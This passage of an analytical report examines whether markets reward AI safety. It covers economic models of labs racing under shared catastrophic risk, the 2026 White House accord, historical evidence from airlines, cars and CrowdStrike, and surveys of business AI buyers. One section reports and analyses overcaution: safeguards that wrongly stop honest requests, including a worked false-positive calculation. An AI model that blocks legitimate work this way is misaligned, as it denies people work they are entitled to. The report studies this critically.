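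The provider may also do too little training, because bargaining gives it only part of the benefit. Suppose it charges a flat subscription and gets half of what each deployer gains. If β and the other quantities stay the same, and quadrupling the provider's data only doubles its usefulness to deployers, the provider will do about a quarter of the training that would maximise the industry's profit. It will do even less if it charges by the amount of text processed. The deployers would be better off if they jointly paid for more, but each negotiates alone and has no reason to pay for the others' benefit.

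In a brief discussion of markets with more than one provider, Tsoy concludes that if switching is costly, fees fall but investment stays the same. If a free model of equal quality is available, total investment is generally lower, since nobody earns a fee for training that benefits everyone. Making the provider share the deployers' existing liability also changes nothing, because the provider adds the expected cost to its fees. Adding new liability usually helps, as long as more training can prevent most of the accidents it covers.

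The providers in this extension compete on price, and none gains by releasing a model earlier than the others. Tsoy leaves out catastrophes, focusing on smaller errors that shrink predictably with more data, and assumes that safety training never makes a model less useful. Writers on AI races usually assume the opposite. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, treats safety work as an "alignment tax" that uses up computing power and time.

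### When developers compete to be first

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs building the most capable AI during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab always uses 5% of its computing power for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. A lab that advances faster reaches each level of capability with less safety knowledge. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

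Two forces make each of the three labs go faster than they would choose together. The first, which Gan calls the contest, is that the lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a large commercial prize. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The second is the hazard externality. A catastrophe would ruin all three labs, but each counts only its own loss, a third of the total.

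Competing labs would need a reduction in risk about 33 times larger to accept a month's delay than labs that all followed one rule. A month's delay lowers a competing lab's expected payoff by about 0.25% because later money is worth less, and by another 2.5% because its odds of winning fall, or 2.75% in total. Since the lab counts only a third of the loss from a catastrophe, it will accept the delay only if a month's delay by every lab would lower the accumulated risk by three times as much, or about 8.3%. Labs that all followed one rule would arrive together, so a delay would not change anyone's odds, and they would count the whole loss. They would accept the extra month for a reduction of 0.25%.

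Gan's baseline scenario gives these results:

| Situation | Computing power used for capability research | Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, but arriving early does not help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule that maximises the labs' joint payoff | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
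| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

These figures are not estimates of what real labs are doing. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, and Gan calls them illustrative. Gan then set the value of a head start so that three racing labs would put exactly 50% of their computing power into capability research, the share assumed for full speed. The 18-month length of the race is therefore an assumption. The 69 months is calculated, but it depends on the same assumptions, including a particular rate at which safety research reduces danger.

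The results depend on how dangerous the technology is. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, a common rule lowers the chance to about 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Averaged over the order in which Gan removes the two forces, the contest's share of the gap between racing and a common rule also falls from 65% to 44%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no value for a head start makes labs choose the assumed 50%, because discounting and the hazard externality alone would push them beyond it.

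Racing can go too far in other models too, but they differ on how much the number of companies matters. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most mental work at least as well as people. When more companies share the same pool of resources, more of it goes to speed. With enough companies, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda's explanation is "Because other firms are racing" (UChicago Harris, 2026). A company that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

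Polborn (2025), a co-author of that paper, had earlier reached a different result in a model of rivals who take risks to win a prize. The main danger came from adding a second competitor, and further competitors made everyone less reckless. The most reckless competitor determined whether a given level of risk could last. Gan finds that if every added lab brings its own danger, each lab may slow down as the number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. A government that merged AI companies to reduce the danger would therefore be relying on details that the models have not settled, unless it merged them all into one.

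Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show that a race between two companies is not inevitable. Each company earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed, and a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible once the leading company gets ahead of it. Let u be the rate at which a company gains from its own progress, v the rate at which it loses from its rival's, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the fastest possible development. In the simplest version, the risk of disaster is constant whenever technology is ahead of safety. Then:

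- If the risk is below (1 − g)(u − v), the companies cannot keep to a safe pace.
- If it is above (1 − g)u, always racing is not stable, because a company would do better to slow down.
- In between, both racing and keeping pace with safety are stable, and which one happens depends on what each company expects of the other.

For example, if u is 2, v is 1 and g is 0.5, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1, and a risk of 0.6 falls in the uncertain range between them. If safety research speeds up so that g is 0.75, the thresholds drop to 0.25 and 0.5. A risk of 0.6 is now above both, which rules out permanent racing. Faster safety progress makes restraint easier because companies have to give up less growth to stay safe.

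If Fudenberg and Koh's model is right, accident research that customers pay for might make a slower race possible as well as improve products. Gan's model is less hopeful. When safety research becomes more productive, the labs respond to the lower danger by racing faster, which cancels between 26% and 34% of the benefit in the cases Gan reports. The two models differ partly because Gan's labs choose one speed and keep to it, while Fudenberg and Koh's companies can watch each other and respond. Those companies lose some of that ability when new AI models stay secret. If a company can develop an AI model internally for long enough before its rival finds out, an agreement to keep pace may no longer be stable, even though both would prefer it.

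Companies in both models earn nothing by making their products more reliable. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, revenue depends only on how capable the technology is, and safety progress comes from outside the companies.

### The White House accord

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor, and let an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

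Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because each lab still gains just as much from going faster. A voluntary promise to slow down would also do little. If one lab cut its capability research to the level set by the common rule, its two rivals would cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. UChicago Harris reports a more optimistic finding from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, that rivals should slow down in response to a convincing commitment and that everyone can end up better off. Rivals also slow down in Gan's analysis, but only slightly.

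Audits might still make the labs do more safety research. Gan tests this by making every lab use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%. The labs respond by putting the remaining 75% into capability research, leaving none for customers, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance falls to 4%.

Gan's model does not represent how well the audits work, so this result does not show whether they are effective. A good audit could stop a dangerous release that the model treats as certain. But Gan also notes that the accord doesn't require the companies to publish what the auditors find. Publication could have helped a bank decide which supplier is safer, a benefit that private audits don't provide and the model leaves out.

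Gan's other way to slow the race is for every lab to publish each capability discovery immediately. No lab could then get ahead, so they would stop competing and slow to the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, companies publish late or not at all, and publishing would also help foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

### What a model with both customers and catastrophes would have to show

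Tsoy and Gan reach opposite conclusions about competition, but their models make different assumptions, so they do not contradict each other. Tsoy leaves out catastrophes and any reward for being early. In Gan's baseline, customers use 45% of the labs' computing power, but their payments do not count towards what the labs try to maximise, so a lab could not profit from reliability even if every customer demanded it.

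In Gan's baseline, a month of delay reduces a lab's expected payoff by 2.75%. At the pace of the common rule, the lab recovers less than 0.1% through lower risk to itself. By a rough calculation, customers would have to make up the difference of about 2.7% for every month the lab spent on safety, which is roughly $13 billion a month for a lab worth $500 billion. In the version with a 25% chance of catastrophe, where a head start is worth less, the figure is about $2.5 billion a month. Both figures depend on Gan's assumptions, and smaller payments would still slow the race somewhat.

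The payments would also have to reward delay itself, which customers have little reason to pay for. Customers who want the newest model immediately, as some of Anthropic's did, make delay more expensive than Gan assumes.

Tsoy's model includes a measure of how useful a provider's safety data is to a deployer, since the data does not quite fit the deployer's task. A combined model would need a similar measure of how much the research that prevents ordinary errors also reduces the risk of catastrophe. If that measure were close to zero, customers could pay generously for reliability without making a catastrophe much less likely.

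Customer revenue could also speed up or slow down the race. Serving customers uses chips that a lab would otherwise use for research, so a lab that valued its revenue might slow down. But revenue also buys more chips, an effect missing from Gan's model, where the supply of computing power grows at the same rate whatever the labs earn. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, and that the extra resources lower the danger when there are few companies and raise it when there are many. If revenue works like any other resource, it could make AI safer in a market with two labs and more dangerous in a market with six.

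Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, come closest to combining the two sides. In their model, companies profit from a product that benefits customers, but an unsafe product can cause a catastrophe for which the company pays only part of the damage. Each of two companies decides whether to release its AI now or test it first. A company without rivals would release its AI at the best time for society only if the ratio of the harm it does not pay for to the harm it does pay for equaled the ratio of customers' benefit to its own profit. If customers gain $2 for every $1 of profit, for example, the company should pay for a third of the harm. Paying for all of it would make the company too cautious, because it ignores the customers' gains.

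Competition can distort companies' release decisions even when liability is set correctly. If the first company to release wins a larger share of the market, both may release too early. This is more likely when their technologies are similar, because if one is safe, the other probably is too, which increases the gain from releasing first. Competition can also delay release too long. If a rival's release would reveal whether the technology is safe, each company may wait for the other to take the risk, so that neither releases a product that both would profit from trying out.

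This model lets companies choose when to release but not how much to spend on research, so it cannot show whether customers would pay for enough accident research. Choi and colleagues recommend that governments set liability at the right level and reduce the advantage of being first, though they accept that governments may have few ways to reduce that advantage. Where fear of missing out drives the race, they think direct regulation of risky releases may be justified.

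## How far markets punished unsafe airlines, cars and software

Economists who model safety and competition have to assume how much a company loses when its product hurts someone. Researchers have measured that loss in older industries, usually with share prices.

### Measuring a loss from a share price

An event study compares a company's share price after an accident with what the wider market would have led investors to expect. Stephan (2018), in *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices*, an undergraduate thesis, sets out the usual steps for a car recall:

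1. Take 120 trading days that end shortly before the announcement, and fit a straight line relating the share's daily return to the market's. The line has an intercept α and a slope β.
2. For each day around the announcement, predict the share's return as α + β × the market's return.
3. Subtract the prediction from the actual return. The difference is the abnormal return.
4. Add up the abnormal returns over a few days, average the totals over many recalls, and test whether chance alone could explain the average.

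Suppose α is 0, β is 1.2, and the market falls 1% on the day of a plane crash. The airline's shares should fall 1.2%. If they fall 3.2%, the abnormal return is −2%, which is a loss of $40 million for an airline worth $2 billion.

An airline's share price moves for many reasons, so it is hard to tell how much a single crash affected it. If abnormal returns typically stray 2% from zero by chance, their average over 100 crashes will typically stray only 0.2%, which is small enough for a real effect to stand out.

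Event studies are an imperfect measure of what customers do. Investors react to all the losses they expect, including those from repairs, lawsuits and new regulations, so the fall in share price can overstate how many customers left. The fall can also understate what accidents cost the company, because investors had already factored some accidents into the share price.

### Airlines

Customers should be able to discipline airlines if they can discipline any industry, because a crash is almost impossible to hide and most of the people it kills are customers.

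Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, pointed out that airlines can insure against most of the direct costs of a crash but not against losing passengers. They estimated how much traffic U.S. airlines lost after crashes between 1960 and 1985. They found little or no loss after crashes that happened before Congress deregulated fares and routes in 1978, and only weak signs of a loss after later ones.

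The transport economist Ian Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, puts the loss in that study at 10–15% of one month's traffic. He also cites research on Taiwan that found a larger loss, about 22% a month for two and a half months. Moses and Savage, in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, value the American loss at about $40 million in revenue for an average-sized jet airline. Shareholders lost much less, about $4.5 million on average. If a life is worth $1 million, a crash that kills 100 people costs society $100 million (not counting the aircraft), more than 20 times what shareholders lost.

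These losses are also much smaller than those in Shapiro's theory of reputation, where customers never forgive a seller for cheating. At a discount rate of 10%, that seller loses the equivalent of ten years' premium. An airline that loses 15% of one month's traffic loses about 1.25% of one year's premium, or 1/800 as much. Passengers have good reason to be more forgiving than Shapiro's customers, because a crash does not prove that the airline was careless. But if they are this forgiving, reputation alone gives an airline very little reason to spend money on safety.

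Investors seem to care whether the airline was to blame for a crash. Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, found that share prices fell significantly after crashes that were the airline's fault, such as those caused by pilot error, but not after other crashes. They attributed part of the fall to higher insurance premiums and the rest to damage to the airline's reputation. An average over all crashes therefore understates how much an airline loses when it is at fault.

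Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, also found large share price movements after accidents, but they attributed these to short-term trading, which in their view gives managers no direct reason to make flying safer. Even if short-term trading does cause the movements, a manager who owns shares still loses money when the price falls, though this incentive is weak if the price soon recovers.

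Savage explains that passengers rarely choose between airlines on safety because they have little way to compare them. They can recognise a notorious airline, but crashes are too rare to rank the others, and many have such unusual causes that it is unclear what they imply about the airline. More useful figures, such as how often engines shut down in flight, are hard to get and interpret. Even statisticians usually can't distinguish the safety records of similar airlines in the same region. An airline that spent more on safety would struggle to prove it, so it could not charge higher fares.

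Airlines also prefer not to mention safety. *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) cites the historian Richard Popp's finding that by the 1930s airlines kept mountains, night flying and maintenance work out of their advertisements. But Pan Am advertised its security in the 1980s. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed one of its planes over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people, 11 of them on the ground. The aviation security expert Glen Winn told Gioino that this disaster finally convinced the industry to stop using the word "safe".

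### Who deserves credit for safe flying

Flying is statistically the safest way to travel, even though passengers barely punish individual airlines. An airline has some reason to avoid crashes even if its passengers do not care. In Savage's model, an airline's expected safety cost per flight is what it spends on prevention plus the chance of a crash times what the crash would cost it. If a crash would cost it $200 million, training that lowers the chance by one in 100 million is worth $2 a flight. Insurance weakens this incentive unless premiums depend on each airline's own record, and Moses and Savage thought premiums did not follow those records closely enough.

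A crash at one airline can also drive customers away from its competitors. Savage cites a study by Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues in which people rated 30 common risks and dreaded commercial flying most. Frightened people may stop flying altogether. In Taiwan, a crash at one airline temporarily cut traffic at the others by about 5%. Each airline therefore gains when its competitors are safer, but it can't make them safer by itself. American aviation companies lobbied for the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which made the federal government responsible for licensing pilots and certifying aircraft, because they believed the public would not fly in large numbers without it. Customer demand helped make flying safer by giving these companies a reason to ask for regulation.

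Today the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets minimum standards for aircraft, maintenance and pilots. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents, publishes the probable cause and recommends changes. The FAA can then order every American operator of a faulty aircraft model to fix its planes. After a crash at one airline, its competitors' planes become safer too, which would not happen if passengers only switched airlines.

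The Boeing 737 MAX shows how much can depend on regulators. After the first crash, in October 2018, airlines kept flying the plane and passengers kept boarding it, often without knowing which model they were on. After a second crash in March 2019 brought the death toll to 346, regulators around the world grounded the plane.

Airline deregulation is a rough test of how price competition affects safety. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, notes that Congress abolished the agency that controlled fares but kept the FAA, which regulates safety. Cato accepts that there were solid reasons to fear that price competition would make airlines give up any safety margin above the FAA's minimum. But accident rates kept falling. That may be because the safety rules stayed in force, though jets, radar and flight simulators were also improving.

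Less profitable American airlines had more accidents, particularly the small and midsize ones, so the rules were not the only influence on safety. One reason, according to Savage, is that an airline close to bankruptcy can save money on maintenance now and leave its creditors to bear the cost of a later crash.

No study cleanly divides the credit for airline safety between customers and regulators. Savage notes that minimum standards can narrow the differences between airlines, so their similar safety records could be explained by either regulation or passengers' ignorance of which airlines are safer. The evidence suggests that regulators and investigators deserve most of the credit. Passengers stay away only briefly after a crash, and investors punish the airline mainly when it is found to be at fault, which requires someone to establish the cause.

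### Cars and drugs

A car's owner usually can't tell that an airbag is faulty until it fails, and the failure may also hurt people in other cars. Similarly, patients may not know whether a drug or an illness harmed them. Regulators can demand recalls of both cars and drugs, and these recalls make hidden faults public.

Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, found that shareholders of companies that recalled cars or drugs lost far more than the recalls cost. For cars, their loss was about twelve times the direct cost. If customers cause most of the difference, they punish unsafe products severely.

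Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) disputed the result for cars in a paper with the same title. They corrected the classification of some recalls and dropped any that overlapped with another recall by the same company, because an event study cannot separate the effects of two announcements that come close together. Only one of the remaining recalls significantly affected the company's shares. They also found no significant effect on competitors, although Jarrell and Peltzman had found that competitors lost money too. Stephan later repeated the analysis with recalls of more than 250,000 vehicles.

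| Study | Car recalls | Years | Average abnormal return over 11 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jarrell and Peltzman | 63 | 1975–1981 | −2.48% |
| Hoffer and colleagues | 29 | 1975–1981 | −0.31% |
| Stephan | 201 | 1980–2016 | +0.3% |

Neither of the two later averages differs significantly from zero. Stephan's sample is large enough that its margin of error excludes an average loss of more than about 0.4%. That limit is consistent with Hoffer and colleagues' estimate but not with Jarrell and Peltzman's. But 26 of the 201 recalls moved the share price significantly in a five-day window, when chance alone would produce about 10. The 26 include a General Motors recall for ignition faults and a Toyota recall for accelerator pedals, each covering more than 3 million vehicles.

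Stephan's thesis measures a recall by the number of vehicles, although recalling 250,000 cars is a bigger event for Kia than for Ford. It also cannot show that recalls are harmless to carmakers, because investors may have come to expect a certain number each year. Despite these weaknesses, the large penalty Jarrell and Peltzman found looks like a product of how they chose their sample.

Carmakers may learn from recalls even if investors ignore them. Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert, in *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, followed 27 carmakers from 1995 to 2011. Larger recalls were followed by fewer injuries and fewer recalls, partly because the cars became more reliable. This is some of the best evidence that public failures lead companies to fix underlying problems. Part of the improvement may be luck, since a carmaker will probably do better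 after an unusually bad year anyway. The regulator's power to demand another recall may also have mattered more than customers did.

### Software before CrowdStrike

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson blamed much of computer insecurity on incentives. His main rule was to expect trouble when the people who could protect a system do not suffer when it fails. When an American customer disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong, but in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the burden of proof fell on the customer, who found it almost impossible to meet. Banks in those countries grew careless, and fraud became widespread. American banks had much less fraud although they spent less on security.

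Insecure computers harm bystanders for the same reason. Attackers often take over many ordinary computers and use them to flood a website with traffic. Anderson, following the economist Hal Varian, suggested that someone might happily pay $100 to protect a computer from viruses but would hardly pay $1 to stop attackers using it against Amazon. *Information Security Economics*, which Anderson later wrote with Tyler Moore, compares an insecure computer to a coal fire, whose owner does not pay for the damage from its smoke. It mentions a proposal by Jean Camp and Catherine Wolfram to create tradable permits for security holes, like those for carbon emissions.

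Software sellers also had strong reasons to hurry. A program becomes more valuable as more people use it, and switching to another one is expensive, so the first company to win a large market tends to keep it. Anderson called it "perfectly rational" for companies in such markets to follow what people called the Microsoft philosophy of "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version ...".

Customers could not easily check the result. Anderson imagined a program with a million bugs, each of which shows up on average once in a billion hours of use. An attacker who tests it for 1,000 hours a year will find about one bug. A defender who tests it for 10 million hours a year will find about 10,000, but that is only 1% of the total, so the defender will probably miss the attacker's bug. Anderson gives the defender 100,000 bugs and 10%, apparently an arithmetical slip that overstates the defender's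 chances.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price*, by Rahul Telang and Sunil Wattal (2007), found that a software company's shares fell by about 0.6% on average when a security flaw in its product was announced. The loss was larger if the flaw was severe, the market was competitive, the company was small, or no fix was ready at the time of the announcement. These losses give companies a reason to fix known flaws quickly, but less reason to look for undiscovered ones, especially since software licences usually disclaim most liability for damage.

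### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Hospitals postponed operations and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion, more than CrowdStrike's yearly revenue of about $4 billion. Within hours, it was widely known that CrowdStrike had caused the crashes.

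CrowdStrike's shares fell 11% on the day of its July 2024 outage and more than a third within a few weeks, but they had recovered the whole loss by early 2025. An event study that stopped after a few days would have greatly overstated the lasting damage.

Most CrowdStrike customers stayed after the outage. In AllMind's transcript *CRWD Q3 2025 Earnings Call*, which covers the following quarter, CrowdStrike's chief executive said that customer retention was stable and that the yearly value of the company's subscriptions had grown by more than 27%. A year later CrowdStrike reported a further rise of 23%, to $4.92 billion. In August 2026 it announced that it was keeping an even larger share of its customers' business and had added a record $333 million of yearly subscriptions in one quarter.

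These figures come from CrowdStrike, and they don't prove that customers forgave it. The company kept customers partly by giving many of them extra products for a while. Replacing security software on thousands of computers is also slow and risky. Some customers probably concluded that the company had learned its lesson, since it published the cause within weeks and began sending such updates to a few computers first. In that case the outage led to better engineering, and the threat of losing customers may have helped, even though few left.

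People who had bought nothing from CrowdStrike had less influence. Stranded passengers sued it, but a federal judge in Texas dismissed their case in 2025 because federal airline law overrode their claims. Insurers paid for some of the damage. Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026) describes a dispute over $5 million of the airline's losses, after seven other insurers had paid their shares. Homesite replied that third parties had already compensated United in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

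Regulators concentrated on the airlines. The US Department of Transportation investigated Delta, which took days longer than its competitors to recover from the 2024 outage, and closed the case in 2026, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*. The government had set up a Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, partly modeled on the board that investigates plane crashes. It never reviewed the outage, and the government dismissed its members in January 2025.

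### What carries over to AI

In airlines, cars and software, the seller's typical loss was modest or short-lived, even when everyone could see the failure. AI developers may face larger or smaller losses. A business can punish frequent failures more severely than airline passengers punish crashes if it can count a model's errors and switch models more easily than CrowdStrike's customers could replace their security software. Rare failures, and failures that harm outsiders, are more like the cases in which customers did little.

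Accident rates helped make flying safe, but they are mostly missing for AI. Researchers can calculate them for airlines because they can count both crashes and flights. With AI models, the developers hold the figures on use, and nobody collects a complete record of accidents. Driverless cars are an exception, because their operators can count miles and crashes.

Investigators can also usually work out why a plane crashed. CrowdStrike found the programming error behind its outage, and anyone with the faulty file could reproduce the crash. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that its developer set by training rather than by hand, so the developer may know what the model did without knowing why. Unless somebody can establish the cause, investors cannot punish careless companies and spare unlucky ones, as they did in Mitchell and Maloney's study.

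Aircraft also change slowly. An airliner may fly for 25 years, so a fix made after one crash protects passengers for decades, and even rare faults have time to appear. AI developers release new models every few months. A company may withdraw a model before anyone discovers its rarest faults, and the model's good record is only limited evidence about a more capable successor. Investigations would still be worthwhile if similar training methods gave successive models the same faults, but they would have to be much faster than plane crash investigations, which often take a year or more.

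One of Anderson's warnings applies directly to audits of AI companies. The US government used to do its own evaluations of the secure computer products it planned to rely on. Under a later international scheme, the Common Criteria, sellers paid commercial laboratories to evaluate their products, which encouraged them to look for the most lenient laboratory. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed cases, and the scheme had not worked satisfactorily in any of them. Under the White House accord of September 2026, each AI company hires its own auditor. Banks, hospitals or government agencies that depend on a model could instead jointly choose and pay the auditor.

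## What buyers of AI say they want and what they reward

A company that wants to automate its invoices can run two AI models on last month's invoices and count each model's mistakes. Individual users are often more like airline passengers, because they ask a model for things they can't check themselves.

### What businesses say they want

Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* reports that 55% of 820 business decision-makers surveyed in the first half of 2026 named reliability and the management of hallucinations as their top challenge in adopting AI. Futurum advises technology companies, so it benefits when customers have problems that those companies can sell solutions to, but academics had found much the same a year earlier.

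For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build AI agents and interviewed 20 teams whose agents already served real users. Most of the researchers worked at American universities, and a few worked at IBM and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Thirteen companies funded the work, including IBM, Intesa Sanpaolo, and two sellers of AI models, Google and Amazon.

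The main results come from the 86 respondents whose agents were in full use or in a pilot. The top priority for 38% was core technical performance, which covers reliability, robustness and the capacity to serve more users. Only 17% put compliance with rules first, and 3% put governance first.

Most teams make their agents reliable by restricting them. Of the 60 respondents who gave a figure, 68% let the agent take at most ten steps before a person steps in, and 47% allow fewer than five. One team's agent can read the company's systems and write bug reports, but only engineers can change anything. About half of the agents serve the company's own employees, who can catch mistakes before they do much harm.

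Teams keep tasks short because an agent's errors accumulate with each step. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, makes its errors independently and cannot recover from them. It will finish a 10-step task correctly about 90% of the time, but a 100-step task only 37% of the time. To finish 100 steps as reliably as 10, it would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time. Customers who want to hand over longer tasks therefore have a reason to pay for a tenfold cut in errors, which a developer is unlikely to achieve by blocking bad answers one at a time. This is one of the better reasons to expect demand for reliability to drive real accident research.

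When Pan and colleagues collected their data, though, customers were doing most of the reliability work themselves. Fourteen of the 20 teams used models without further training and made their products reliable by designing the system around the model. A team that restricts an agent to reading files spends its own money on reliability, and none of that money goes to the developer. In Tsoy's model, too, safety work by deployers and safety work by the provider largely substitute for each other. Pan's study ended in November 2025, and agents have become much more capable since, so the ten-step limit is probably out of date.

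Even the people who build agents often cannot measure their agents' reliability. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no fixed set of test tasks with known answers. They relied on user comments, monitoring of the agent in use, and A/B tests, which compare results from users given different versions. Coding agents are easier to evaluate because an engineer can run the program and see whether it works. A team whose agent helped doctors' offices get approval from insurers learned of mistakes only later, from financial losses or delays for patients.

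Teams also told the researchers that they prioritize output quality over security, although 69% of the agents in the survey retrieve confidential data. This fits Kolt's argument that buyers will not pay for security they cannot judge.

Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own professional networks and studied only teams that had got an agent working. Companies that gave up because their agents made too many mistakes are missing, so the study may understate how much reliability matters to buyers. On the other hand, people can tell a researcher that reliability comes first without having to act on it, so their answers may overstate how much it matters.

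### What businesses pay for

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, surveyed 150 technical leaders in mid-2025. It estimated that Anthropic had 32% of the market for models that businesses build into their own software, compared with 25% for OpenAI and 20% for Google. In the previous year, 66% of the businesses moved to a newer model from the same supplier, and only 11% changed supplier. Menlo concluded that businesses cared more about performance than price.

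An investor has a reason to publish figures that flatter its investment, but people without a stake also put Anthropic ahead. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) placed it first in the AI race in June, "thanks largely to its early focus on enterprise customers". That focus could have helped because businesses value safety, because they buy a lot of AI for coding, or because they spend more than consumers do.

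Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 offers a rough way to tell these explanations apart. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports revenue of $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. Anthropic had been growing faster before that. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, attributes the slowdown mainly to users disliking several of Anthropic's recent Opus models and being impressed by OpenAI's Astra. He also mentions problems over how long Anthropic keeps customers' data when they use its Fable model, and a possible seasonal dip.

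None of these explanations concerns accidents or alignment. If customers had chosen Anthropic mainly for its safety, a better model from a competitor should have made less difference. This is one commentator's reading of one quarter, and some of what people disliked in the Opus models may have been unreliability. Still, it suggests that a reputation for safety does little to keep Anthropic's customers when its models fall behind.

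Businesses seem willing to pay for quality when a mistake would waste an expert's time. Seventeen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used the most capable commercial models available, because the cost was negligible compared with the salaries of doctors or senior engineers. For example, if the person who checks a model's work costs $60 an hour, a model that saves two minutes of checking per task is worth an extra $2 per task. The other three teams used free, open models, either because they ran so many tasks that the fees added up or because rules kept them from sharing sensitive data.

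Businesses can also punish a supplier quickly, at least in principle. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic must pay for the cloud computing it has ordered. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts those commitments at $750 billion. Some of the cloud contracts require minimum payments however little Anthropic's customers buy, so Anthropic would lose a great deal if they left.

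In practice, leaving a supplier is harder. Teams write their instructions and tests around the behavior of a particular model, and Pan and colleagues found that even a newer model from the same supplier could break an agent that had worked well, so some teams kept the old model running beside the new one. The difficulty of switching gives customers a reason to want predictable models, but it also protects a supplier whose model turns out to have a hidden fault.

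### Safeguards that get in the customer's way

Customers who want a model to make fewer mistakes do not necessarily want it to refuse more requests. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic described their safeguards differently when they released new models in September 2026. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate work for cyber misuse or unauthorised behaviour, and slow or stop it. Anthropic advertised that its safeguards would interrupt people less, promising 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions and, for some users, about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

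Most people a safeguard stops are probably honest, because dishonest users are rare. If 100 of every million requests are malicious, a filter that catches 90% of those and wrongly stops 0.1% of the rest will stop 90 malicious requests and about 1,000 honest ones. About 92% of the people it interrupts would then be customers with a fair complaint.

A developer can respond to these complaints with or without research. A more accurate filter could stop the same 90 malicious requests and only 150 honest ones, which would cut interruptions by about 78%. The developer could also just make the filter less strict, which would let more malicious requests through. Customers would notice about the same improvement either way, and they could not tell from a figure such as 85% fewer interventions which change the developer had made. The people a missed attack would hurt would care a great deal about the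 difference, but most of them are not customers.

Sometimes a customer objects to a developer's limits on how its models may be used. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the label in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Nolan (2026) describes the dispute in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* and adds that Anthropic expects it might lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

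The dispute is about misuse rather than accidents, and few customers have the power of a government. The Pentagon would presumably welcome a better-tested model, unlike a ban on surveillance.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Executives selling a model have good reason to say that safety pays. But in a prospectus they have to tell investors what could go wrong, and investors can sue if the prospectus leaves out something important. On October 26, Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies file before they first sell shares to the public. Its risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Lawyers tend to list every conceivable danger, so the inclusion of a risk is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks it is.

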